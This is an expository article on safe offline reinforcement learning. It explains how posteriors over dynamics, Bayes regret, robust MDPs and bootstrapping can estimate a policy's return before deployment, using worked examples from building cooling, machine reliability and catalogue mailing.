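# Safe offline reinforcement learning: estimating online performance and regret from a posterior over dynamics

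## What offline learning leaves unknown about a policy before deployment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions from numerical rewards. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed log of past decisions and their results without running new trials, so nobody has seen the finished policy act before it is deployed.

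As an example, a controller runs the cooling plant of a large office building. Every few minutes it reads the room temperatures, the weather and the number of people in the building, which together make up the state. It then takes an action, such as setting the temperature of the chilled water, and receives a reward. The reward is minus the cost of the electricity, with a further deduction if rooms grow too warm. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state.

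A Markov decision process (MDP) joins these parts into one mathematical object. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, a discount factor $\gamma$ and the dynamics, which give the probability of each next state after a given state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action alone. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less: at $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mathcal{M}$ is

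$$J^{\pi}(\mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Most reinforcement learning is online: the agent tries actions, many of them poor at the start, and observes what happens. Poor actions do no harm in a simulator. But Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that patients, students or customers are hard to simulate accurately, so the early mistakes would affect real people. Normal operations already produce logs. In medicine, these would be treatment histories, with the physicians' choices as the actions.

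*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes live experiments by DeepMind and Google that saved about 9% and 13% of the energy at two commercial sites. It lists evaluation and learning from offline data among the difficulties. In 2025, Zhan and colleagues reported savings of 14–21% from offline reinforcement learning in a production data centre, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

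### Where the log stops

The behaviour policy is the policy, or mix of policies, that produced the log. In the example, it is the building's operators and their existing software. A learned policy can only improve on them by acting differently, and a different action also changes the states that follow. Suppose the operators nearly always kept the chilled water between 6 and 9 °C, and the learned policy sets it to 12 °C. An hour later, the rooms may be warmer and more humid than any in the log. The policy then has no data for its next choice, which may take the plant further from the conditions in the log. Researchers call this mismatch between training data and conditions of use distributional shift.

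Levine and colleagues use a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues to show how quickly errors can accumulate. If a policy learns by imitation from logged states labeled with correct actions, it may still err with probability $\epsilon$ on states from the same distribution. Over a run of $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because a single mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the policy keeps erring until the run ends. If the policy can also obtain correct actions for the states it reaches itself, the bound grows only as $H\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the bounds are 10 and 0.1 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. These are worst-case bounds, but they assume that the policy learns from the correct action for every logged state, information an offline agent normally lacks.

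Whether a policy runs into this trouble depends on coverage, that is, on how well the log represents the states and actions that the policy would reach. Jiang and Xie express it through the concentrability coefficient:

$$C_{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}.$$

$d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $d^{D}(s,a)$ is the share of the log with that state and action. If a policy would spend 10% of its time on a combination that makes up 0.1% of the log, the coefficient is at least 100. If the combination is missing from the log, the coefficient is infinite. In one of Jiang and Xie's error bounds for an estimated return, a coefficient 100 times as large requires 100 times as much data to give the same bound. Coverage depends on the policy as well as the log, so a log that covers a cautious policy well can still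 cover an ambitious one badly.

Coverage also limits what any algorithm can guarantee. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2021 proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues that a sufficiently large log allows a near-optimal policy if the optimal policy's coefficient is finite, but that no algorithm can guarantee a result better than the behaviour policy if it is infinite. Extra assumptions can reduce the coverage needed. Jiang and Xie note that if the quantities to learn are linear in a few known features, the log need only cover the relevant directions among those features. The estimate then depends on the linearity assumption wherever data are missing.

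According to *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), running a standard online algorithm on the log can produce policies that fail catastrophically, because their value estimates are badly wrong outside the data, while pure imitation often cannot surpass the behaviour policy. Most offline methods try to avoid both problems by penalising departures from the log. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe this conservatism as the field's dominant design principle, but argue against making it the default for policies that will keep improving after deployment. They also mention that the environment may change after the data is collected. No amount of logged data can show, for example, how a building will behave after a later refurbishment.

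### Two gaps in offline practice

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2026) identifies two gaps between what offline learning promises and how people use it: the lack of a reliable way to estimate a policy's online return from logged data alone, and the lack of a fully offline way to choose an algorithm's settings.

In ordinary supervised learning, such as training an image classifier, the developer can estimate the error rate by setting aside some labelled images and counting the errors on them. By a standard inequality that Jiang and Xie quote, 10,000 such images give the true error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A policy has no such test set. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a developer can check a dynamics model (a learned predictor of the next state and reward) on held-out transitions,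 but checking the policy would require the true dynamics. Held-out transitions from the cooling plant show how well the model predicts at 7 °C, but very little about how well it predicts at 12 °C. Off-policy evaluation, which estimates one policy's return from data collected by another, is meant to provide the missing estimate, but it has its own problems.

Hyperparameters include network size, learning rate and the strength of the penalty for departing from the logged data. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found that in many offline learning papers, researchers choose them by running candidate policies in the target environment, often without documenting the number of runs. They distinguish this from strict "zero-shot" deployment, in which a developer trains one policy offline and deploys it without first interacting with the environment or adapting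 the policy afterwards.

To measure how much the hidden trials matter, Jackson and colleagues trained 20 policies per algorithm with randomly drawn settings. They simulated a developer who has eight of these policies and can test them one episode at a time before choosing one. None of the ten algorithms did well on all nine datasets. Three model-based methods, originally tested only on simulated locomotion, did not beat plain imitation on any non-locomotion dataset, however many trials the developer had. More testing could make the choice worse for a while. In one task, some policies were mediocre on average but occasionally had an excellent episode, and a developer with few trials tended to prefer them. In a real building, each trial would take a day, with people working inside.

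A trustworthy offline estimate of return would do much to close both gaps, since a developer could rank settings by it. SOReL, the method that Fellows and colleagues propose, aims to provide one. The name stands for "Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning", and "safe" here means that the policy acts predictably, so its owner knows enough about its performance to decide whether to deploy it. Much of the literature instead calls a policy safe if it respects an explicit limit. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), for example, presents an algorithm that starts from an offline-trained policy and keeps to its constraint throughout further learning. A policy can have one of these properties without the other. A cooling policy with a perfectly predictable return may still let a server room overheat once a week, if the saving on electricity outweighs the penalty for overheating. Another policy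 may never break the temperature limit but cost far more to run than expected.

### A posterior over environments

A single dynamics model gives a single prediction, with no indication of how far the log supports it. The Bayesian approach keeps many candidate environments and weights them by how well they explain the log. Let $\theta$ stand for one hypothesis about the dynamics and rewards, and let $p(\theta)$ be its prior probability, fixed before anyone looks at the data. For a log $\mathcal{D}_N$ of $N$ transitions from state $s_i$ and action $a_i$ to reward $r_i$ and next state $s'_i$, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

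$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_N) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=0}^{N-1} p(r_i, s'_i \mid s_i, a_i, \theta).$$

The formula does not include the behaviour policy, so a log may mix the decisions of several operators. The behaviour policy still matters because it determines which states and actions the log contains.

In an example with invented figures, the building's cooling coils are either strong or weak. If they are strong, water at 12 °C keeps the rooms cool on 90% of afternoons. If they are weak, it does so on 30%. Both hypotheses give the same predictions for water between 6 and 9 °C, so even years of data at those temperatures do not change their relative probabilities. If the log also contains two afternoons at 12 °C, because of a mistyped setting, and the rooms stayed cool both times, the likelihoods are $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for strong coils and $0.3^2 = 0.09$ for weak ones. Starting from even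 odds, the posterior probability of strong coils is $0.81/(0.81+0.09)$, or 90%. Without those two afternoons it would have stayed at 50%, which comes entirely from the prior. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that many environments can behave identically on the logged states and actions and still differ everywhere else.

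The example contains two kinds of uncertainty. Not knowing whether the coils are strong is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with data from more afternoons at 12 °C. Even strong coils fail on one afternoon in ten, and this is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness in the environment that more data would not remove. Running a policy in environments drawn from the posterior gives a distribution of returns, called the predictive return, whose spread reflects both kinds. Averaging the returns of many runs within each environment leaves mainly the epistemic part.

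Computing the exact posterior is usually infeasible for neural networks. A common substitute is an ensemble of networks, trained separately from different random starting points and treated as samples from the posterior. In the version Fellows and colleagues describe, each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state and reward. The variances represent aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between the means represent epistemic uncertainty. For example, five networks' predictions of room temperature might be within 0.2 °C of each other for water at 7 °C but span 5 °C for water at 12 °C. This spread is only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, because networks with the same design and training data can make the same mistake, so their predictions can agree and still be wrong. Ni and colleagues list more reliable uncertainty estimates among the open problems.

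### Return and regret

An expected return of 110 means little to someone who does not know whether 115 or 300 was possible. Regret measures the shortfall. The true regret of a policy $\pi$ in the real environment $\mathcal{M}^\star$ is

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = J^{\pi^\star}(\mathcal{M}^\star) - J^{\pi}(\mathcal{M}^\star),$$

where $\pi^\star$ is the best policy for that environment. Bayes regret averages the same shortfall over the posterior:

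$$\text{Regret}_{\text{Bayes}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}_N)}\left[J^{\star}(\theta) - J^{\pi}(\theta)\right],$$

with $J^{\star}(\theta)$ the highest expected return possible in environment $\theta$. This maximum does not depend on $\pi$, so the policy with the lowest Bayes regret is also the one with the highest expected return averaged over the posterior.

The table continues the example, again with invented returns. The best possible return is 120 if the coils are strong and 100 if they are weak.

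| Policy | Return, strong coils (90%) | Return, weak coils (10%) | Posterior average | Bayes regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cold water (7 °C) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| Always warm water (12 °C) | 120 | 20 | 110 | 8 |
| Warm water, back to cold if rooms heat up | 118 | 90 | 115.2 | 2.8 |

Always using warm water has a Bayes regret of 8, but its true regret is 80 if the coils in the real building are weak. Bayes regret is an average over environments, and weak coils add little to it because the posterior gave them a probability of 10%. A bad prior can widen the gap between Bayes regret and true regret. If it led to a posterior that put 99% on strong coils, the Bayes regret would fall to 0.8, but the true regret in a building with weak coils would still be 80.

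Regret is also harder to estimate than return. The log has ample data on the cold-water policy, so its return of 100 is almost certain, but its regret is either 0 or 20, depending on what warm water would have done. A model has to be accurate only where the policy goes to predict its return, but to predict regret it must also be right about the best return available anywhere, including in regions without data. A posterior gives a value of $J^{\star}(\theta)$ for each sampled environment, but finding it takes a separate optimisation each time, and the result may depend on those regions. The general upper bound on regret is of little help, since it is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ for rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$.

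### Policies that use what they observe

The third policy in the table does best on average because it reacts to evidence. A Bayes-optimal policy is the history-dependent policy with the highest expected return averaged over the posterior. In a fully known MDP, an optimal policy needs only the current state. When the dynamics are uncertain, earlier observations also matter because they help identify the environment. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a room that has four doors, only one of them unlocked, and an image that indicates which. A policy that looks only at the current state and misreads the image will push at the same locked door for the whole episode, while one that remembers the failed attempt will try another door. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy without memory can fall far short of the best adaptive one.

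Martin (1967) and Duff (2002) gave this kind of problem its standard form, the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Its state combines the ordinary state with the current posterior, which Bayes' rule updates after every transition. Solving this larger process as an ordinary, known MDP gives a Bayes-optimal policy. Such a policy values an action for its immediate reward and also, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts it, for the information it provides about the environment, so an action with a poor immediate reward may be worth taking for the information alone. According to Asmuth (2012), in *Learning is planning*, the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the history the process retains, and exact solutions are feasible only for the simplest models. Evaluating an existing policy takes much less computation, since it only requires sampling environments from the posterior and running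 enough rollouts, or simulated runs, in each of them.

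## Small discrete problems where the posterior can be computed exactly

If an environment has only a few states and actions, its posterior over dynamics follows from counting transitions in the log. For one state and one action, the unknown is a list of probabilities, one for each possible next state. A convenient prior over such lists is the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

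$$p_1^{\alpha_1-1}\,p_2^{\alpha_2-1}\cdots p_m^{\alpha_m-1}.$$

If the log contains $n_j$ transitions to state $j$, the likelihood is proportional to $p_1^{n_1}\cdots p_m^{n_m}$. Multiplying it by the Dirichlet prior gives another Dirichlet distribution, with parameters $\alpha_j + n_j$, so the prior has the same effect as extra observations. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) gives an example in which ten logged transitions lead to three states 3, 2 and 5 times. If all $\alpha_j = 1$, the prior treats every list of probabilities as equally likely, and the posterior has parameters (4, 3, 6) and mean probabilities of about 0.31, 0.23 and 0.46. The true probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

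Drawing one list of next-state probabilities from the posterior for every state and action gives a complete environment. If a fixed policy has transition matrix $P$ and expected rewards $R$ in that environment, its expected returns from all states are $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}R$. Repeating the draw gives a distribution over these returns. Although the posterior over dynamics is exact, the distribution of returns usually has to be estimated by sampling, with an error that more draws can make as small as desired.

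### A machine with an unknown survival rate

When there are only two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution is called a Beta distribution, and one unknown probability is enough to show how the estimates behave. Suppose a machine pays 1 at every step while it runs, survives each step with unknown probability $p$ and never restarts. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value $V$ (its expected return for a given $p$) satisfies $V = 1 + 0.9pV$, so

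$$V(p) = \frac{1}{1-0.9p}.$$

The log shows 8 survivals in 10 trials. A uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), so the posterior is Beta(9, 3), with density $495\,p^8(1-p)^2$. It supports several different answers to the question of what the machine is worth:

| Estimate | Survival rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0.80 | 3.57 |
| Posterior mean of $p$ | 0.75 | 3.08 |
| Posterior mean of the value | – | 3.45 |
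| Posterior median | 0.76 | 3.20 |
| 5th percentile | 0.53 | 1.91 |
| 95th percentile | 0.92 | 5.85 |

The second and third rows use the same posterior but differ by 12%. The value 3.08 comes from averaging the survival rates and evaluating a single machine with the average rate, while 3.45 comes from evaluating every possible machine and averaging the results. Long runs account for the difference. A machine with a survival rate of 0.75 survives ten steps with probability $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6%. Averaged over the posterior, the probability is 12.4%, because some of the possible machines are very reliable and contribute most of the long runs.

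$V(p)$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average over $p$ is at least its value at the average $p$. The gap widens as later rewards count for more. With no discounting, the average machine runs for 4 steps in expectation, while the average over machines is 5.5. The direction of the error depends on the problem. If each step gave a reward of −1 instead of 1, evaluating the average model would overestimate the value.

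Suppose the owner could instead use an older machine with a known value of 2.8. The new machine is worse if $p$ is below 0.714, which has a posterior probability of 35%. Deploying the new machine is still better on average, because it would be only slightly worse in most of the bad cases and much better in many of the good ones. Between these two options, its Bayes regret is about 0.17, compared with 0.82 for keeping the old machine. An owner who wants 95% confidence of doing at least as well as before should wait for more data. If a longer log contained 80 survivals in 100 trials, the probability that the new machine is worse would fall to about 3%.

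These figures depend on the prior. Suppose the true survival rate is 0.7, so the machine is worth 2.70, but the owner trusts a brochure and starts from Beta(95, 5), which has the same weight as 95 survivals in 100 trials. The same log then gives Beta(103, 7). The posterior mean value rises to about 6.5, the 5th percentile rises to 5.1, and the probability that the old machine is better falls to about one in a billion. The log gives little sign of the mistake, because two or more failures in ten trials have a 9% probability under this prior. If 70% of trials end in survival, the owner needs 1,150 trials to bring the posterior mean of $p$ down to 0.72.

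### Mailing catalogues to 1.72 million customers

Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) measured the same kind of error in a real business in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*. They use "internal variance" for aleatoric uncertainty, here the randomness of individual customers, and "parametric variance" for epistemic uncertainty about the model's probabilities and rewards. Averaging over many customers removes most of the internal variance but not the parametric variance, because the same wrong model affects every prediction.

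Their formulas expand the matrix inverse $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$ around the true model and keep terms up to second order. Since the true model is unknown, they then put the estimated probabilities and rewards in its place. The main analysis is classical, with true parameters that are fixed but unknown, and a Bayesian version gives almost identical expressions unless the prior is informative. For the machine, a second-order expansion around the posterior mean adds half the curvature of $V$ times the posterior variance of $p$:

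$$V(0.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}V''(0.75)\operatorname{Var}(p) \approx 3.08 + 0.34 = 3.42.$$

The exact answer is 3.45. Without discounting, the same approximation gives 4.9 instead of the exact 5.5, so it is less accurate when the distant future matters more.

The data came from the women's clothing division of a mail-order company. Every two to three weeks, the company decided which customers should receive a catalogue. Mannor and colleagues described each customer by the time since the last purchase, the number of items bought and their average price. They divided each measure into four levels, which gave 64 states. They then split 164 million observations into 250 subsamples of about 657,000, estimated a model from each, and treated the model estimated from all the data as the true one.

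Under the company's existing policy, the true value was $28.54 per customer, with all states weighted equally. The 250 estimates averaged $28.65, but 95% of them fell between $26.59 and $30.49. That spread is about 14% of the true value, which is wide for models with roughly 10,000 observations per state. The bias was much smaller than the spread, which is consistent with the theory that bias is inversely proportional to the number of observations and the standard deviation to the square root of that number.

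The predicted error bars were also accurate. At a discount factor of 0.98, the true value lay within one predicted standard deviation in 68.8% of subsamples and within two in 95.5%, close to the 68% and 95% expected for a normal distribution. At 0.996, these shares fell to 63.0% and 92.2%.

These conditions were favourable because the log came from the policy under evaluation, so coverage was complete. Mannor and colleagues also sampled individual transitions instead of whole customer histories, which guaranteed that the data satisfied the Markov assumption. The results therefore support the error formulas, but do not show whether 64 states describe a customer well enough to predict what a new mailing policy would earn.

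Searching for a better policy introduced a further error, because optimisation favours actions whose estimated values happen to be too high. The best policy for the full dataset was worth $33.59, about 17% more than the existing one. When Mannor and colleagues optimised a policy on 1% of the data, or 1.6 million observations, the model built from those observations overestimated the policy's value by an average of 6.3% of the optimal value, or about $2. With 20% of the data, the overestimate was 1.6%, and the policy's real value was about 0.9% below the optimum.

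Mannor and colleagues propose choosing the policy on one part of the log and estimating its value on another. This removes the optimistic bias but leaves less data for finding a good policy. It also requires the errors in the two parts to be independent. They warn that if the models fitted to the two parts share a wrong assumption about the form of the dynamics, the second model will have the same error as the first.

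### Choosing a policy and predicting its return from the same data

An exact posterior with a correct prior needs no such split. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that some procedure selects after examining the log $\mathcal{D}$, and let the prediction be its posterior mean return,

$$\hat J = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})}\left[J^{\hat\pi}(\theta)\right].$$

Given the log, $\hat\pi$ is one particular policy, however hard the procedure searched for it. If nature drew the real environment $\theta^\star$ from the prior and the log from that environment, then $p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})$ is the distribution of $\theta^\star$ given the log. It follows that

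$$\mathbb{E}\left[J^{\hat\pi}(\theta^\star)-\hat J \mid \mathcal{D}\right]=0.$$

The prediction is unbiased for every possible log, and therefore also on average over logs. By the same argument, the selected policy's return falls below its posterior 5th percentile with probability 5%.

For example, suppose an owner has ten machines, each with a survival rate drawn independently from the uniform distribution, tests each one ten times and buys the one with the most survivals. Over many repetitions, the value predicted from the chosen machine's observed survival frequency averages 7.9, but its true value averages 5.5. Its posterior mean value also averages 5.5, while evaluating the average model gives 4.9, for the reason given above. Decision analysts call the shortfall from 7.9 to 5.5 the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* summarises a 2006 paper in which Smith and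 Winkler proved the effect and proposed the same solution, ranking options by posterior means.

Dawid pointed out in 1994 that a posterior distribution is the same whether someone chose the quantity of interest before or after seeing the data. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, examined this result by simulating drug screening with groups of ten compounds, which had independent true effects and noisy measurements. Senn recorded a randomly chosen compound in 500 runs and the compound with the highest measurement in another 500. Bayes' rule gives an expected true effect of 0.2 times the measurement in both cases, and the fitted slopes were 0.19 and 0.20.

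That agreement depended on the effects being independent. If the compounds are chemically related, the weak results of the others are evidence against the apparent winner. In one of Senn's calculations, the best compound has a measured effect of 3 and the others average 1. A prior with independent effects gives the best compound a posterior mean of 2. If there are 100 compounds and the prior makes all their true effects equal, its posterior mean drops to about 1.01.

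Statisticians still disagree about whether the posterior should account for selection. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) says that the posterior appears immune to selection because the prior treats the parameters as independent, and reports that Harville (2022) argued for conditioning the posterior on the selection itself. The identity above still holds for an analyst who has the complete log and a correct joint prior, because the selection adds no information to the log, but selection can matter to someone who sees only the winner's record.

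A wrong prior does more damage after selection. Suppose that all ten machines have the same survival rate of 0.7, but the owner keeps the independent uniform priors. The best record will usually be 9 or 10 survivals out of 10, and the posterior mean value of the chosen machine averages 4.8, while its true value is 2.7. Under a prior that allowed for a common survival rate, the records of the other nine machines would have lowered this estimate. The usual product of separate Dirichlet priors has the same weakness in larger problems because it treats every state and action as unrelated to the rest. A search across hundreds of them with little data each can therefore resemble picking the luckiest of many machines.

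### Policies that protect against bad cases

A policy with the best posterior mean may still have an unacceptable 5th percentile. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, therefore optimise the percentile directly. Their problem is to find the policy and the largest return $g$ such that

$$\Pr_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})}\left(J^\pi(\theta)\ge g\right)\ge 1-\epsilon.$$

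For $\epsilon = 0.05$, this is the policy with the highest 5th percentile. A talk on the work, Mannor (2007), *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty*, explains that finding this policy is NP-hard in general, even if the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain. If the transitions are known and the uncertainty about the rewards is normally distributed, however, the problem becomes a second-order cone programme, which standard software solves efficiently.

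In the talk's experiment, a machine ages through 50 states, and in each state the owner can repair it or wait. Before the last state, a repair costs about 130, with very little uncertainty, and waiting costs almost nothing. In the last state, the cost of waiting has mean 100 and variance 800, while the cost of a repair has mean 130 and variance 20. Waiting has the lower mean cost, but at the 99th percentile it costs about 166, compared with 140 for a repair, so someone guarding against the worst 1% of cases would choose the repair if only these two costs mattered. Mannor compared the policy based on mean costs with a percentile policy and a worst-case policy, and the three followed different repair schedules.

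For uncertain transitions, Delage and Mannor use an approximation with second-order terms similar to those in the mail-order study. According to the talk, it is practical for about 1,000 states, and its distance from the percentile optimum shrinks as the smallest transition count grows. The guarantee is therefore weak if any relevant action has very little data in the log.

Steimle et al. (2021) explain in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* that finding the policy with the highest weighted average return over several candidate models is also NP-hard, and that exact methods had been limited to small problems. The policies they consider depend only on the current state. Evaluating a given policy is still easy.

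Robust MDPs make a lower bound on return easier to compute. The analyst defines an ambiguity set for each state and action, which is a range of plausible transition probabilities around the estimate, and then finds the policy with the highest return under the least favourable probabilities in every set. If the sets contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, this worst-case return is a lower bound on the policy's true return with the same confidence.

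The usual sets come from inequalities that hold for any distribution, and they tend to be very wide. For the example with three states and ten transitions, the formula in Petrik and Russell gives a 90% set with a radius of about 1.05, measured by the sum of absolute differences, where the largest possible distance between two distributions is 2. For the single machine, a similar inequality would put the 95% lower bound on the value at about 1.6, compared with 1.9 from the posterior.

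Petrik and Russell replace these sets with Bayesian ones. The simpler version uses posterior draws to find the smallest radius at which the set contains the true probabilities with the required posterior probability. Their second method, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), relies on needing a bound only for the policy that will be deployed. It solves the robust problem, takes the resulting values of the next states, and uses posterior draws to check how low the expected next value could plausibly be. It then adjusts the sets and repeats until the bound is safe for the policy it has found. The reasoning is the same as in the selection result, because the chosen policy and its computed values are fixed given the log. RSVF may never reach a safe bound, in which case the analyst can fall back on the simpler sets.

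In a test with one state, one action and five possible next states, Petrik and Russell drew the true probabilities from the prior and simulated 200 datasets of each size. A method with 95% confidence may overestimate the return in 5% of cases. RSVF overestimated it in 5%, while the simpler Bayesian sets and the distribution-free ones never did, so their bounds were lower than necessary. The estimate from the average model was closest to the true return but gave no meaningful protection against overestimating it.

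The methods were more conservative in complete MDPs. On RiverSwim, a standard small test problem, the simpler Bayesian sets improved only slightly on the distribution-free ones because the prior was uninformative. RSVF clearly outperformed both. In a model of a growing animal population, with 20 states and two actions, an informative prior helped both Bayesian methods. But none of the robust methods produced any violations in either problem, so even RSVF was too pessimistic.

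Two features of the method explain much of this. The method assumes that the worst case occurs in every state and action at once, which is very unlikely under the posterior. It also divides the permitted error among all state-action pairs. With 40 pairs, a total of 5% leaves 0.125% for each, or about the lowest of the 1,000 posterior draws that Petrik and Russell used per pair. Their datasets had the same number of samples from every state, so the experiments did not test the uneven coverage of ordinary logs. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) continues this work, again using robust MDPs because the percentile problem itself is NP-hard. It argues that a reliable lower bound lets the owner collect more data or keep another strategy before a bad policy causes harm.

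### What changes when the posterior is approximate

In larger problems, a computable distribution $q$ takes the place of the exact posterior. The chosen policy is still fixed given the log, but the average return under $q$ need not equal the average under the true posterior $p$, and so the prediction can be biased. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{q}[J^{\hat\pi}]-\mathbb{E}_{p}[J^{\hat\pi}]\right|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{TV}(q,p),$$

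where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $q$ and $p$ give to any event. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a distance of 0.05 allows an error of up to 5 in a return that cannot exceed 100. For a policy chosen in advance, the error could go either way. A policy optimised under $q$ is more likely to benefit from its overestimates, which brings back the optimistic bias in the mail-order data.

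Approximating the posterior can distort percentiles more than averages. For the single machine, suppose the approximation is a Beta distribution with the correct mean survival rate of 0.75 but half the correct standard deviation. The mean value falls from 3.45 to about 3.2, which errs on the side of caution, but the 5th percentile rises from 1.9 to 2.4, so the owner would think the bad cases are much milder than they are.

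A finite number of draws can cause a similar problem even if each draw is exact. A policy optimised on 20 sampled environments will look better on those 20 than it really is. With an exact posterior, the analyst can evaluate the policy on as many new samples as needed, whereas a neural ensemble is limited to the models already trained.

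## Bootstrapped models and other estimates of a fixed policy's return

A developer can also obtain a spread of plausible environments without choosing a prior, by resampling the log. This is the bootstrap, a general statistical method in which the analyst draws many new datasets from the original one and records how much an estimate varies between them. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, use it to find a lower bound on the return of a fixed policy, meaning one chosen before the analysis. For a log of $n$ trajectories (complete runs), they proceed as follows:

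1. Draw $n$ trajectories from the log at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Fit a dynamics model to the resampled log.
3. Simulate the policy in that model and average its returns.
4. Repeat $B$ times, sort the $B$ estimates and take the one at position $\delta B$ as the lower bound with confidence $1-\delta$.

Hanna and colleagues use $B = 2{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$ in their experiments, so the bound is the 100th lowest estimate. It should be too high in about 5% of cases when the log is large, but no theorem guarantees this for a log of a given size. They therefore call such bounds "semi-safe".

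Hanna and colleagues first tested their methods on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must reverse up one hill to gain the momentum to climb another, and loses a point at every step until it arrives. The log came from a policy that chose among three actions at random, while the policy under evaluation needs about 35 steps to reach the goal. The model was a table of transition frequencies between discretised positions and velocities. If a resampled log had no data for a state and action, the model left the car where it was, which lowers the estimated return and so makes the estimate more cautious. They computed bounds from 400 separate logs of each size and compared them with the average return of a million real runs. The error rate was well below 5%, except with only two trajectories, when every method's error rate could exceed 5%.

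The second test, CliffWorld, has continuous positions and velocities, and its true dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise. A linear regression model soon gave a tight bound. Hanna and colleagues also tried a model that used the square and cube of each state variable but not the variable itself. This model cannot represent linear dynamics, and its bound quickly settled below the best achievable one and did not improve with more data. Here the error was safe because it made the bound too low, but another wrong model could just as well settle on a bound above the true return. Resampling does not reveal the problem because all 2,000 models share it.

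With a suitable model, the method reached a tight bound with less data than the importance-sampling methods that Hanna and colleagues tested, although one of those was tighter on the smallest Mountain Car logs. They also derived a limit on the model's bias. For runs of $L$ steps and rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$,

$$\left|\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)\right|\le 2\sqrt{2}\,L\,r_{\max}\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\pi\,\|\,\hat p_\pi\right)},$$

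where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real distribution of trajectories to the model's. The divergence adds up over the steps. If it is only 0.001 per step, a run of 100 steps with rewards of at most 1 has a total of 0.1, and the formula allows an error of 89 in a return that cannot exceed 100. Standard inequalities permit a constant a quarter as large, but that still leaves 22. Hanna and colleagues consider the limit too loose to subtract from the bootstrap bound. They use it instead as a reason to check the model's error on held-out data, reweighted towards the actions of the new policy, and to switch methods if that error is high.

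### How a bootstrap differs from a posterior

The bootstrap resembles a posterior whose prior adds no observations. Suppose a log has $n$ transitions from one state and action, and a share $\hat p_j$ of them lead to state $j$. Resampling these transitions gives shares with mean $\hat p_j$ and variance $\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)/n$. A Dirichlet posterior with all prior parameters at zero has the same mean and almost the same variance, with $n+1$ in place of $n$.

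For the machine with 8 survivals in 10 trials, the 5th percentile of its value is 2.2 from the bootstrap and 1.9 from the posterior with a uniform prior. With 10 survivals in 10 trials, the two methods differ much more. Every resample then contains ten survivals, so the machine never fails in any bootstrapped model and the bootstrap's lower bound is 10, while the posterior's 5th percentile is 3.2. If the true survival rate is 0.95, the machine is worth 6.9 and has a 60% chance of surviving all ten trials, so the bootstrap bound is too high 60% of the time, despite its nominal error rate of 5%.

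In *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kostrikov and Nachum (2020) resample single transitions and prove that the bootstrap intervals become correct as the log grows, provided that every state and action the policy visits has at least a fixed minimum probability in the data. Continuous problems almost never meet this condition. To get around this, they propose mixing a small amount of a fixed prior into the estimated probabilities, much like adding the extra observations of a Dirichlet prior. The intervals then have the right coverage for the modified estimate, which may differ from the policy's true return.

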